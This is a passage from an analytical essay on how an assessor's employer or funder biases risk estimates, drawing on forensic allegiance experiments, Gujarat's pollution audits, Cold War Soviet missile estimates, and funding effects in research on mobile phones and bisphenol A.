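The experiment shows that the client affected the scores, but not why. Both sides paid the same, so the amount of money can't explain the gap. The hint of future work or a feeling of being on a team might. The lawyer's remarks could also have mattered as information, since an expert who hears that these offenders are an especially dangerous group has some reason to expect high scores, although the scoring is supposed to depend on the file. Because no expert scored the files for a neutral client, we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's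 too low, or both.

### Who would have taken the work anyway

An employment effect doesn't rule out a selection effect, and courtrooms seem to have both. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. Neal also measured their attitudes to the death penalty on a scale from 1 to 9, with higher numbers for stronger support. There were 206 usable answers from people who practised where the death penalty existed:

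| Whose cases they would accept | Share of psychologists | Average support for the death penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prosecution, defence or court | 68% | 3.33 |
| Nobody's | 20% | 2.69 |
| Defence only, or defence and court | 9% | 2.04 |
| Court only | 2% | 3.24 |
| Prosecution only, or prosecution and court | 0% | – |

Psychologists who opposed the death penalty most strongly were more likely to work only for the defence. Neal had expected strong supporters to work only for the prosecution, but nobody in the sample would do that. Forensic psychologists also disliked the death penalty more than the general samples in earlier studies, which averaged 4.83 on the same scale.

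Selection therefore shifted the defence's experts towards opposing the death penalty. It also left the whole pool of willing experts slightly more supportive of the death penalty than their profession, because many opponents refused to take part. Comparing the two sides in court would reveal only the first effect.

Neal's survey recorded only what people said they would do, and they stated their attitudes in the same packet, so some may have wanted to look fair-minded. Neal also didn't test whether the opponents' assessments were biased, and someone who opposes executions can still score a file correctly.

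Short gives a *d* of 1.03 for the Texas trials, against at most 0.85 in the experiment, but the difference doesn't measure how much of the courtroom gap is due to selection. The offenders were different. Real experts may also spend weeks with the lawyers who hired them, and may interview different people, so the effect of employment could be larger for them.

Even when experts agree on a score, they can present it in ways that suit their side. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey by Chevalier and colleagues, who asked 109 evaluators of sex offenders how they report the Static-99R. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred to report the chance of reoffending within five years and to compare the offender with a routine sample. Those who usually worked for the prosecution preferred ten years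 and a high-risk sample. Each choice is defensible, but it affects how alarming the same score sounds. Chevalier and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators had chosen their usual side, so the difference could reflect selection, allegiance or both. The way evaluators at state agencies reported scores was closer to that of the prosecution's experts than the defence's.

### Attempts to repeat the effect and to remove it

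Other researchers have found allegiance less reliably than the 2013 experiment might suggest. They have found it more often in the evidence experts emphasise than in the experts' overall conclusions.

McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 specialists in witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old who might have been abused. They assigned each specialist to the prosecution or the defence, and varied whether the officer had asked leading questions. Palo Alto University's summary, *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, reports that the specialists planned testimony favouring their own side when the interview was fairly sound but not when it was blatantly bad, although its title suggests the opposite. The side they were assigned to did not significantly affect their views of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality in either case.

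In *Allegiance Bias in Statement Reliability Evaluations Is Not Eliminated by Falsification Instructions*, Sauerland and colleagues had students act as expert witnesses in a similar case. Each student received a letter from the defence or the prosecution stressing the parts of the file that suited that side. Across three experiments with a total of 405 students, they tended to favour the side that had written to them. Arbiyah and colleagues later used the same case materials and letters but did not find the effect. Short found allegiance among 82 participants who judged whether a police interrogation was coercive. In a second experiment, with only 38 people, a reminder that expert witnesses owe a duty of impartiality did not reduce it.

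Sauerland and colleagues also tried telling students to consider arguments on both sides, and giving them several possible accounts of what had happened. Neither got rid of the bias. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) tested a stricter procedure that Richards Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst deletes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, then favours the explanation with the fewest marks against it, rather than the one with the most in its favour.

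Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany an ambiguous case of alleged child sexual abuse. They randomly assigned each participant to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and about half used Heuer's method. Participants rated the allegation's credibility from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence that had influenced them most. The researchers scored each list from −1 (all the evidence helped the defence) to +1 (all the evidence helped the alleged victim).

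| | Credibility, ordinary method | Credibility, Heuer's method | Evidence score, ordinary method | Evidence score, Heuer's method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worked for the alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Worked for the court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Worked for the defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

On both measures, the gap between the defence's experts and the alleged victim's experts was slightly wider with Heuer's method than without it. The increase could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the method helped.

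Otzipka and Volbert conclude that the client affected the choice of evidence but not the credibility ratings, though their numbers don't support much of a contrast. If the client made no difference, chance would produce variation this large 4.7% of the time in the evidence scores and 6% of the time in the ratings. These results fall on either side of the usual 5% threshold, but they are almost equally strong evidence, and neither is very strong. The researchers had planned for at least 206 participants but couldn't find enough qualified people, so they could also have missed a small benefit from Heuer's method.

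A more obvious remedy is to hide the client's identity from the expert. Wong, Aharoni and colleagues tested this in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (2015). They gave members of scientific societies a made-up theft case and asked for the probability that the defendant had used a certain stairwell. The facts implied a single correct answer. Some participants worked for the prosecution, some for the defence, and some didn't know which. The evidence favoured the prosecution, and among 580 usable responses, participants assigned to that side made larger errors than those assigned to the defence. Wong and colleagues call this modest evidence of allegiance. The blinded participants were not detectably more accurate than the others.

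This result may reflect how hard the question was more than how well blinding works. Without help, 88% of the answers were wrong, and that many mistakes in probability theory could hide a modest bias. Telling participants the answer that a panel of 12 scientists had agreed on did help. The panel had reached the right answer after two rounds of exchanging their reasoning anonymously.

Boccaccini doubted that his own team could run a follow-up to the 2013 experiment. He told Pacific Standard that even without any deception, "nobody's going to believe it."

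### Auditors who no longer depended on the factory

The forensic experiments changed the client but not how the experts were paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed both for auditors who measure industrial pollution in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor to visit three times a year and report their emissions to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been measuring everything they reported.

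The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the ordinary system. For the other half, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
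- They sent engineers from independent colleges to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, they also re-measured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, whose auditors did not expect it. This gave them something close to the truth for both groups. At the ordinary plants, auditors reported 93% of readings for particulate matter (soot and dust) as within the legal limit, but 59% of the re-checks were over it. The auditors' numbers also clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

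| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plants under the ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Some of the ordinary plants were much cleaner than their auditors claimed. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just below the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. So auditors overstated pollution at some plants and hid it at others, and averaging their errors would make them look more accurate than they were.

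Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in ordinary audits falsely showed compliance. Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. The factories seem to have cut pollution in response. Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were emitting 0.21 standard deviations less pollution. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

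The new system appears to have changed auditors' behaviour rather than merely attracting honest firms. Auditors had to volunteer for it, so honest ones could have been more likely to join even though plants were assigned at random. But some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself, the firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. The difference across all firms was 15 points. If the new system had merely attracted honest firms, the difference should have disappeared when each firm was compared with itself.

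This comparison is weaker when it also subtracts the re-checked pollution level, which is available for far fewer readings. The estimated improvement in accuracy is then 0.15 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero 12% of the time. It is also a comparison of firms, not individuals, and a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the plants where they might be re-checked. That would still be a response to the incentives, not a difference between the firms that volunteered and those that didn't.

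We can't tell which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues thought the sample was too small to test each change separately, and that some would fail alone. Without random assignment, for example, a factory could still look for a lenient auditor no matter who paid the fee. The bonuses for accuracy, which began only in the second year, may have had an effect of their own. Reported pollution at the plants in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started, while the ordinary plants showed no such jump. But the bonuses started at all the plants in the new system at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

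The auditors in Gujarat were mostly misreporting on purpose. Someone who invents a reading just under the legal limit doesn't believe he has measured clean air. The trial is therefore good evidence that whoever pays assessors can corrupt their published estimates, and that changing how assessors are hired and paid can largely fix this within two years, at least where an engineer can go back and measure the same chimney. It is much weaker evidence about assessors who sincerely believe their estimates.

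### Whether assessors come to believe it

Duflo and colleagues mention an argument by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If they are right, penalties for lying will do little to correct the bias of an honest auditor. To test this, an experimenter has to find out what people privately think, usually by paying them for accurate answers that nobody else will see.

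In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before trying to negotiate a settlement, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. The motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers' when students learned their roles before reading the file, but only about $6,900 higher when they learned them afterwards. Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for the other pairs.

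The students had nothing to gain from a biased guess, and they lost money if it was wrong. Most of the bias seems to have entered while they read, so it matters whether people study the evidence before or after they acquire a stake in the conclusion. A scientist who studies a hazard for years and then joins an agency may therefore be less biased than one who learns about the hazard on the job.

In later work, Babcock and Loewenstein found that when students had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case, the gap fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700. This result is more encouraging than those from forensic psychology. One possible reason is that the exercise made people argue specifically against their own side, whereas someone who considers "both sides" can still treat them unequally.

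In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied a task closer to auditing. Participants estimated a company's value after being assigned to the side of someone with a stake in the price. They gave both public valuations and private ones, and earned more if the private ones were accurate. The private valuations were biased in the same direction as the public ones, which suggests that participants were not just trying to please a client. These were role-plays, though, and no auditor's livelihood was at stake.

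For *Self-Persuasion*, Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign each team a side at random, so debaters can't choose the one they agree with. The researchers asked them about facts relevant to the motion and paid for accurate answers. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted in favour of their side, and they became more confident in its position. The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory experiments, but they persisted after an hour of listening to the opposing arguments. Increasing the reward for accuracy tenfold made no real difference.

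The debaters' views may have shifted toward their side because they wanted it to be right or thought they would argue better if they believed it. The shift may also have happened because they spent their preparation time looking for arguments on one side and so found more of them. This second explanation requires only a job that directs someone's attention, not a motive to believe anything. An official whose work is to collect reasons for worry about a hazard could become more worried this way, and a company scientist whose work is to collect reasons for calm could become less worried.

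These results make private belief an unreliable refuge from bias, and they mean that an assessor's sincerity isn't good evidence of impartiality.

### How far a short engagement resembles a career

The forensic experts in the 2013 experiment spent 15 minutes with the lawyer and scored a few files. Murrie and colleagues, as quoted by RSOL Wisconsin, argue that allegiance should be stronger in real cases, where experts may deal with a lawyer for months and collect their own evidence. This is plausible, but a long career can also weaken allegiance. Someone who testifies for many years faces cross-examination and may lose work after becoming known as a hired gun. An auditor who works for many factories has less to lose from offending one of them. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend twenty years on a hazard, so we can't learn from these experiments whether a long career strengthens or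 weakens allegiance overall.

These experiments also don't measure drift, because they compare two groups once, soon after they get their assignments. A three-point gap after one meeting might stay at three points for a whole career, grow with every case, or fade as the expert learns. The Gujarat trial lasted two years, but it tracked whether auditors recorded the right number, not whether their opinion of the danger changed.

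The clients in these experiments had obvious preferences. A prosecutor wants a high score, and a factory wants a reading below the limit. The experiments support the claim that assessors lean towards what a client appears to want, but the preferences of a hazard agency's funders are often less obvious.

Bias is also easier to see in a courtroom than at most agencies, because two sides hire experts to assess the same person. If only prosecutors hired forensic psychologists, the scores would still be about three points higher than defence experts would have given, but there would be no defence scores to compare them with. Many hazards have only one body that estimates them. Its assessors could all share the same bias, and an outsider would see only that they agreed.

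## Rival American and British estimates of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s, several American agencies with different budgets to protect estimated how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have in the early 1960s. They used mostly the same evidence, and the true figure later became known. ICBMs can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. The Soviets announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957, and a few weeks later they used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have far more ICBMs than the United States. But according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviets never had more ICBMs deployed than the Americans did during those years.

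### How the agencies recorded their disagreements

The US government's joint view appeared in secret reports called National Intelligence Estimates. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), a file built around a paper by the CIA estimator Howard Stoertz, describes how they were made. A board under the director of central intelligence, who also ran the CIA, drafted each estimate from contributions by all the intelligence agencies. The agency heads then reviewed the draft, and any of them could dissent in a footnote and give different numbers.

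The agencies were supposed to share all their evidence, but they didn't always do so. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, reports that in early 1960 the Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites that it had not given to the joint committee on missiles. The committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, had to demand the list from his own service. A working group then examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one launch site, the known test range, and rated four others as possible and none as probable.

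The declassified estimates show how each agency's numbers changed. All the figures are for ICBM launchers:

| Date of estimate | Army and Navy, for mid-1961 | CIA, for mid-1961 | Air Force, for mid-1961 | Army and Navy, for mid-1963 | CIA, for mid-1963 | Air Force, for mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 140 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
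| June 1961 | "a few" | 50–100 | at least 120 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 | 91 |

The first row comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and the CIA column shows the range from the Estimate's main text. The Army and Navy accepted that range for 1963 but favoured its low end for 1961. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1963 come from the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, and those for mid-1961 from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The range of 10 to 25 in the fourth row is for September 1961, not mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter supply the actual numbers, which analysts worked out later in the 1960s.

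By April 1960, between the dates of the table's first two rows, the working group had finished its search and found no new launch sites. The Army and Navy then cut their forecast for mid-1963 from at least 350 to 200, the CIA stayed in the middle of the earlier range, and the Air Force raised its forecast from 640 to 700. The Air Force's increase looks like drift, since the new evidence gave no reason for it.

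### Whose budget each number served

The US Air Force operated the long-range bombers and was building the ICBMs, so a large Soviet missile force was a good argument for a bigger Air Force. The Army competed for the same defence budget and would have gained from a small Soviet force. Parkinson and Potter counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and concluded that the footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

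Forecasts of Soviet heavy bombers followed the same order. In February 1960, the Air Force expected 200 of them in mid-1963, the main text gave a figure of 130, and the Army expected 75.

The Navy's interest is harder to work out. Money spent on Air Force missiles couldn't go to the Navy, which would favour a low estimate. But the Navy was also developing Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. The more Soviet ICBMs there were to destroy American air bases, the stronger the case for putting weapons at sea, where ICBMs couldn't easily hit them. Critics could therefore have attributed a high Navy estimate to its budget interests too.

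People outside the intelligence agencies also had a stake in the estimates. Thomas Lanphier worked for General Dynamics, which made the American Atlas ICBM. He and Stuart Symington, a senator who had once run the Air Force, told the director of central intelligence, Allen Dulles, that his staff were keeping reports of Soviet missile tests from him. Stoertz recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the CIA looked into this at length and found no such tests. A low estimate suited the Eisenhower administration, which wanted to show that its defence spending was adequate.

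### What the Soviets could build and what they would build

Part of the public argument arose because people compared estimates that answered different questions. In December 1957, the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs some time between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Stoertz told WGBH that the analysts had picked round numbers such as 100 and 500 and asked how soon the Soviets could reach them, without judging whether the Soviets were actually trying to build missiles that quickly. The February 1960 figure of 140 to 200 was a forecast of the programme the analysts thought was under way. Comparing the two figures made the threat appear to fall by more than half, but some of that drop came from the change of question.

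In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that the estimates now dealt with what the Soviets probably would do rather than what they could do. As Stoertz recalled it, Symington replied that somebody had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget books.

But the analysts also had evidence for a lower number. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 ICBM tests by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. This persuaded the panel, and then the agencies, that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. The agencies had also learned that launchers, with their fuel systems, guidance equipment and trained crews, took longer to prepare than the missiles.

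In the CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, the State Department sensibly proposed that every estimate give both the probable number of launchers and the largest number consistent with the evidence. For mid-1961, it put the probable number at 75 to 125 and the largest at 200. The main text included a warning that the Soviets could have built more launchers than they probably had, but no figure, so officials couldn't tell which larger forces they could rule out. An official who thought an underestimate far more dangerous than an overestimate, as in the earlier example of the hospital beds, could reasonably plan for 200. The difference between 200 and the probable number would then be clearly a deliberate safety margin rather than part of the forecast.

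### How well the budget explanation fits

The budget explanation predicts the order of the service estimates but not their overall level. The August 1960 forecasts for mid-1963 were too high by 609 launchers for the Air Force, 309 for the CIA, and 109 for the Army and Navy. If the Army and Navy wanted a low number, something else must have made their forecast too high. If we treat the CIA as neutral, because it had no missiles to buy, the Air Force's interests could explain at most the 300 launchers by which its forecast exceeded the CIA's, which is about half of its error.

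The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so every agency expected them to deploy it widely. This assumption caused much of the shared error. But the SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities, and couldn't hold its fuel for long. The CIA later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and work on a better missile. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting of mass production.

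The State Department's forecast in June 1961 is also hard to explain by budgets. The department would not have received any money for missiles, yet it forecast 200 to 450 Soviet launchers for mid-1963, more than the CIA did. It believed that the Soviets would hurry to build a large force before the United States had many missiles in protected sites. That reasoning could lead someone to a high estimate without any stake in the Air Force's budget.

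It isn't clear when the agencies began to disagree. Stoertz remembered them broadly agreeing until about the end of 1959. The Air Force had the same interest in a large threat before and after that, so if he was right, the interest affected its estimates only once the evidence had become ambiguous, as Kunda's account of motivated reasoning would predict. But the Arms Control Association reports that the agencies already disagreed in late 1957, when the Air Force expected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the CIA expected 100.

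By 1960 the agencies were drawing opposite conclusions from the same facts. The CIA thought long pauses in Soviet testing were a sign of a slower programme, while the Air Force thought the Soviets had stopped testing because they were getting ready to deploy. Nobody had found an operational launch site away from the test range. The Army and Navy took this as evidence that there were few or none, and the Air Force attributed it to good Soviet security. In June 1961 the Air Force conceded that some of its suspected sites might turn out to be mistakes, but added that "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". On that reasoning, a failed search would hardly ever require an assessor to lower an estimate.

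WGBH's interviewer asked Stoertz whether the services had simply seen what would justify their budgets. He didn't think so. He had known some of the officers fairly well and was convinced that most of them believed their own analysis. He said that an officer from the bomber force had a professional conviction that it was sensible for a large country to build a big intercontinental strike force, and naturally expected the Soviets to build one. Stoertz thought the Air Force had sincerely believed its estimate but had held on to it for too long.

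He was speaking many years later about former colleagues, so he may have been generous. But he had been on the other side of the dispute, which makes his view more credible. If he was right, most of the officers weren't reporting strategically, though they could still have been biased, as the randomly assigned debaters were. A selection effect is also possible, since someone who already believes in long-range bombing is more likely to join the Air Force than the Army.

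### The British estimates

British analysts worked from intelligence very similar to the Americans', and perhaps from the same raw material, but their estimates of Soviet ICBMs were more accurate. The British had no part in the American services' competition for money, so this result on its own would support the budget explanation.

For most of the same period, however, British estimates of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Britain but not the United States, were poor. British and American analysts had made different assumptions about what the Soviets wanted, and both groups were reluctant to change them. The British made these errors even though they were outside the American budget contest.

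Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, reports that the Americans underestimated the number of launchers the Soviets would have for these shorter-range missiles in 1963, by roughly as much as they had overestimated the number for ICBMs. He blames ethnocentrism, because the Americans had assumed that the Soviets would give priority to threatening America, when the Soviets were giving priority to Europe. The main text of the August 1960 estimate gave a figure of 250 launchers for mid-1963. The Air Force, the service best known for exaggeration, was right to expect more than the others did. It thought that every missile would have its own launcher, which implied 750.

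### How satellite photographs settled the count

A failed search is informative only if it covered enough ground. If the Soviets had built ten launch complexes scattered at random over the likely areas, American photographs covering a tenth of those areas would have had a 35% chance of missing all ten. Covering half would have reduced that chance to about 0.1%. The American U-2 spy plane could photograph only narrow strips of a vast country, and its flights over the Soviet Union ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. Until then and for a while afterwards, the Air Force could reasonably argue that the missiles might be somewhere nobody had looked.

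In August 1960 a satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. By September 1961, according to the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were likely to be deployed. They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, including two in unsuspected locations, and had found nothing at many of the sites they suspected. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had also told them that Khrushchev was bluffing. The agencies cut their estimate of current strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

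The Air Force still dissented, but its estimate was now much lower. In August 1960, its forecast for mid-1963 was 500 launchers above the Army and Navy's. By June 1961 it was 400 above the middle of their range, and in September it was 150 above the middle of the range that everyone else now accepted. Better evidence had reduced the disagreement by 70% in just over a year, although the estimators still worked for the same organizations.

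The remaining disagreement was partly about what a launch site looked like. Stoertz recalled that Air Force intelligence officers thought a launcher could look like anything, so hundreds might be hidden in areas the satellites had already photographed. The photographs became more convincing as analysts confirmed that the sites in the field looked much like those at the test range. This suggests that rival assessors should agree before a search on what would count as finding nothing, because otherwise anyone who dislikes the result can say the searchers looked for the wrong thing.

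The September 1961 forecast of 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963 was also right, since the Soviets had 91. But it was easier to make than the earlier forecasts, because a launch complex took 18 months to two years to build and much of the mid-1963 force was already under construction or about to be.

### The same agencies in the later 1960s

Satellites gave the agencies a reliable count of existing launchers from then on, but their longer-range forecasts were now too low. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, an introduction to the declassified estimates, reports that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them in the previous decade. The error was smaller as a percentage because the Soviet force was much larger by then. Forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for several years ahead. Photographs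 could show launch sites under construction, but not how many more the Soviet leaders would order. According to the CIA, analysts underestimated the force because they failed to recognise how much those leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

Wohlstetter found the same pattern in 51 predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries made to Congress between 1962 and 1972. One, from February 1962, was that the Soviets would have between 350 and 650 ICBM launchers by mid-1967. The predictions were systematically lower than what the Soviets actually deployed. Yet the secretaries used them to justify their own defence programmes, and had told Congress that the top of their range was above the highest figure in the intelligence estimates. If defence officials inflated threats to get money, the predictions should have been too high.

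Wohlstetter had a position to defend, since he was arguing that the United States was falling behind in the arms competition. But the CIA's review of its own forecasts also found that they had been too low for ICBMs, a result that did not flatter the agency.

The agencies had the same employers and largely the same interests in the later 1960s as in 1960, so a constant interest can't explain why their shared error went from too high to too low. Analysts embarrassed by the missile gap may have overcorrected. The Air Force kept dissenting with higher estimates in the early 1960s, and if it continued to do so, its forecasts would have looked better once Soviet numbers began to climb. The Army and Navy had looked good in 1961 for a similar reason, because their estimates tended to be low and the true number was tiny. An assessor who always leans the same way will sometimes be the most accurate,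 so identifying bias requires forecasts both from periods when the hazard grew faster than expected and from periods when it grew more slowly.

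## Risk findings compared by who paid for them

The agencies that counted Soviet missiles mostly interpreted the same evidence. Many other hazard assessors run their own studies, funded by companies, governments or charities, so a sponsor's interest can affect the data as well as the interpretation. A *funding effect* is a statistical link between who paid for a study and what it found.

### How to measure a funding effect

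To look for a funding effect, researchers collect every study of one question, record who paid for each, and compare the findings by funder. They then check whether differences in study quality could explain any gap. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, most often about drug companies.

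*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) compared the results of mobile phone studies by who funded them. It covered 59 experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit and measured things such as brain activity, hormone levels and symptoms. Three of the researchers recorded each study's funding and results. Two colleagues who didn't know the funders or authors then rechecked the abstracts and titles and got the same answers. The telecommunications industry alone had paid for 12 of the studies, and public agencies or charities for 11. The rest had mixed funding or didn't disclose it.

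Four of the 12 industry studies reported at least one statistically significant effect of the radiation, which makes the odds 4 to 8. Nine of the 11 public studies did, so their odds were 9 to 2. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

(4 ÷ 8) / (9 ÷ 2) = 0.5 / 4.5 ≈ 0.11

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that funding made no difference. The ratio of 0.11 means that the industry studies had about a ninth of the public studies' odds of reporting an effect, which makes the gap look larger than the underlying shares do (33% of industry studies and 82% of public ones). The ratio is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.78. If one more industry study had found an effect and one fewer public study had, it would have been 0.27.

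Huss and colleagues then adjusted for study quality. The odds ratio was 0.14 after adjusting for whether participants and assessors were blind to the exposure, and 0.04 after adjusting for proper randomisation. They had too few studies to adjust for more than one factor at a time, so a combination of differences might still explain part of the gap. The industry studies had a median exposure of 180 minutes, against 20 for the public studies, and none of them tested cognitive function.

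Industry studies also measured more outcomes, which makes the gap harder to explain without bias. They reported a median of 17.5 outcomes, compared with 10 for public studies. If phones have no effect and the outcomes are independent, ten tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result, and 17 or 18 tests have a chance of about 59%. The industry studies should therefore have reported effects more often than the public ones, and more often than they actually did. Outcomes measured on the same people tend to be correlated, which would lower both percentages and might explain the shortfall, but so could unpublished results.

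A sponsor could affect what a study finds or only what its authors say about it. Huss and colleagues recorded both:

| | Industry (12 studies) | Public or charity (11 studies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one significant effect in the article | 4 | 9 |
| Authors concluded that there was an effect | 1 | 5 |
| Authors concluded that there was no effect | 10 | 5 |
| Title stated an effect | 0 | 4 |
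| Title stated no effect | 5 | 2 |

Both the results and the conclusions differed between the two groups. Authors in both groups dismissed some of their own statistically significant results, which is often sensible when a study runs many tests.

### How much depends on sorting the studies

van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 newer studies and compared what all the abstracts reported. Across both periods the odds ratio was 0.55, which chance could easily explain. But most of the industry studies were early ones and most of the public studies were late, and early studies reported more effects whoever paid for them. This hid part of the difference. After an adjustment for the year of publication, the odds ratio was 0.20, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.85.

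The newer studies alone provide much weaker evidence of a funding effect. The published odds ratios imply that 1 of the 9 industry studies reported an effect in its abstract, against 9 of the 33 public ones. Two further studies, both of which reported effects, had industry money, but a university acted as a firewall between the scientists and the sponsor. Van Nierop and colleagues counted these two as mixed funding. If they had counted them as industry studies, the share reporting effects would have been 27% in both groups (3 of 11 industry studies and 9 of 33 public ones).

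Their choice was reasonable, since the sponsor probably didn't influence how the scientists collected or reported the data. It may even suggest that a sponsor's control over a study matters more than its money, though two studies can't establish that.

### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A, a chemical used to make polycarbonate plastic and the linings of food cans, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Manufacturers and many university scientists have disagreed for decades about whether it does harm at low doses, meaning doses below the lowest that regulators presumed harmful.

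Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes, in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A* (2005), reviewed 115 published studies and found that 94 reported significant effects at low doses. Vom Saal (2005), in *Low-dose BPA*, counted reported effects in 94 of 104 government-funded studies and in none of the 11 industry-funded studies. If each industry-funded study had had the same 90% chance of reporting an effect as the government-funded ones, the probability that none of the 11 would do so would have been far below one in a billion.

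Luck therefore can't explain the gap, but differences in how the two groups ran their studies might. Vom Saal and Hughes argued that many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat unsuited to detecting oestrogen's effects. They also criticised some industry studies for ignoring their positive controls, animals given a substance already known to have an effect. If those animals don't respond either, the experiment can't show that bisphenol A is safe.

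*Critical evaluation of key evidence on the human health hazards* attributes the gap to the kinds of study each funder supports. Industry mostly pays for studies that follow the standard protocols regulators require, while public money mostly pays for exploratory research into new mechanisms, often with few animals. The paper argues that it is naive to infer bias from the funder, because the two kinds of study have different aims. This is a fair objection to the raw counts, which weren't adjusted for study design. However, the sponsor still has an influence if it benefits from paying only for the kind of study that is less likely to find harm.

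The type of study also affects how much weight regulators give it. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, regulators relied mainly on a few industry-funded studies that followed the official rules when they kept declaring bisphenol A safe. *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health* examined eight animal studies that reported harm and that the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed between 2009 and 2013. The agency dismissed seven of them, for reasons such as unclear methods or too few doses or animals. Industry's 11 studies therefore probably influenced regulators more than their share of the literature suggests.

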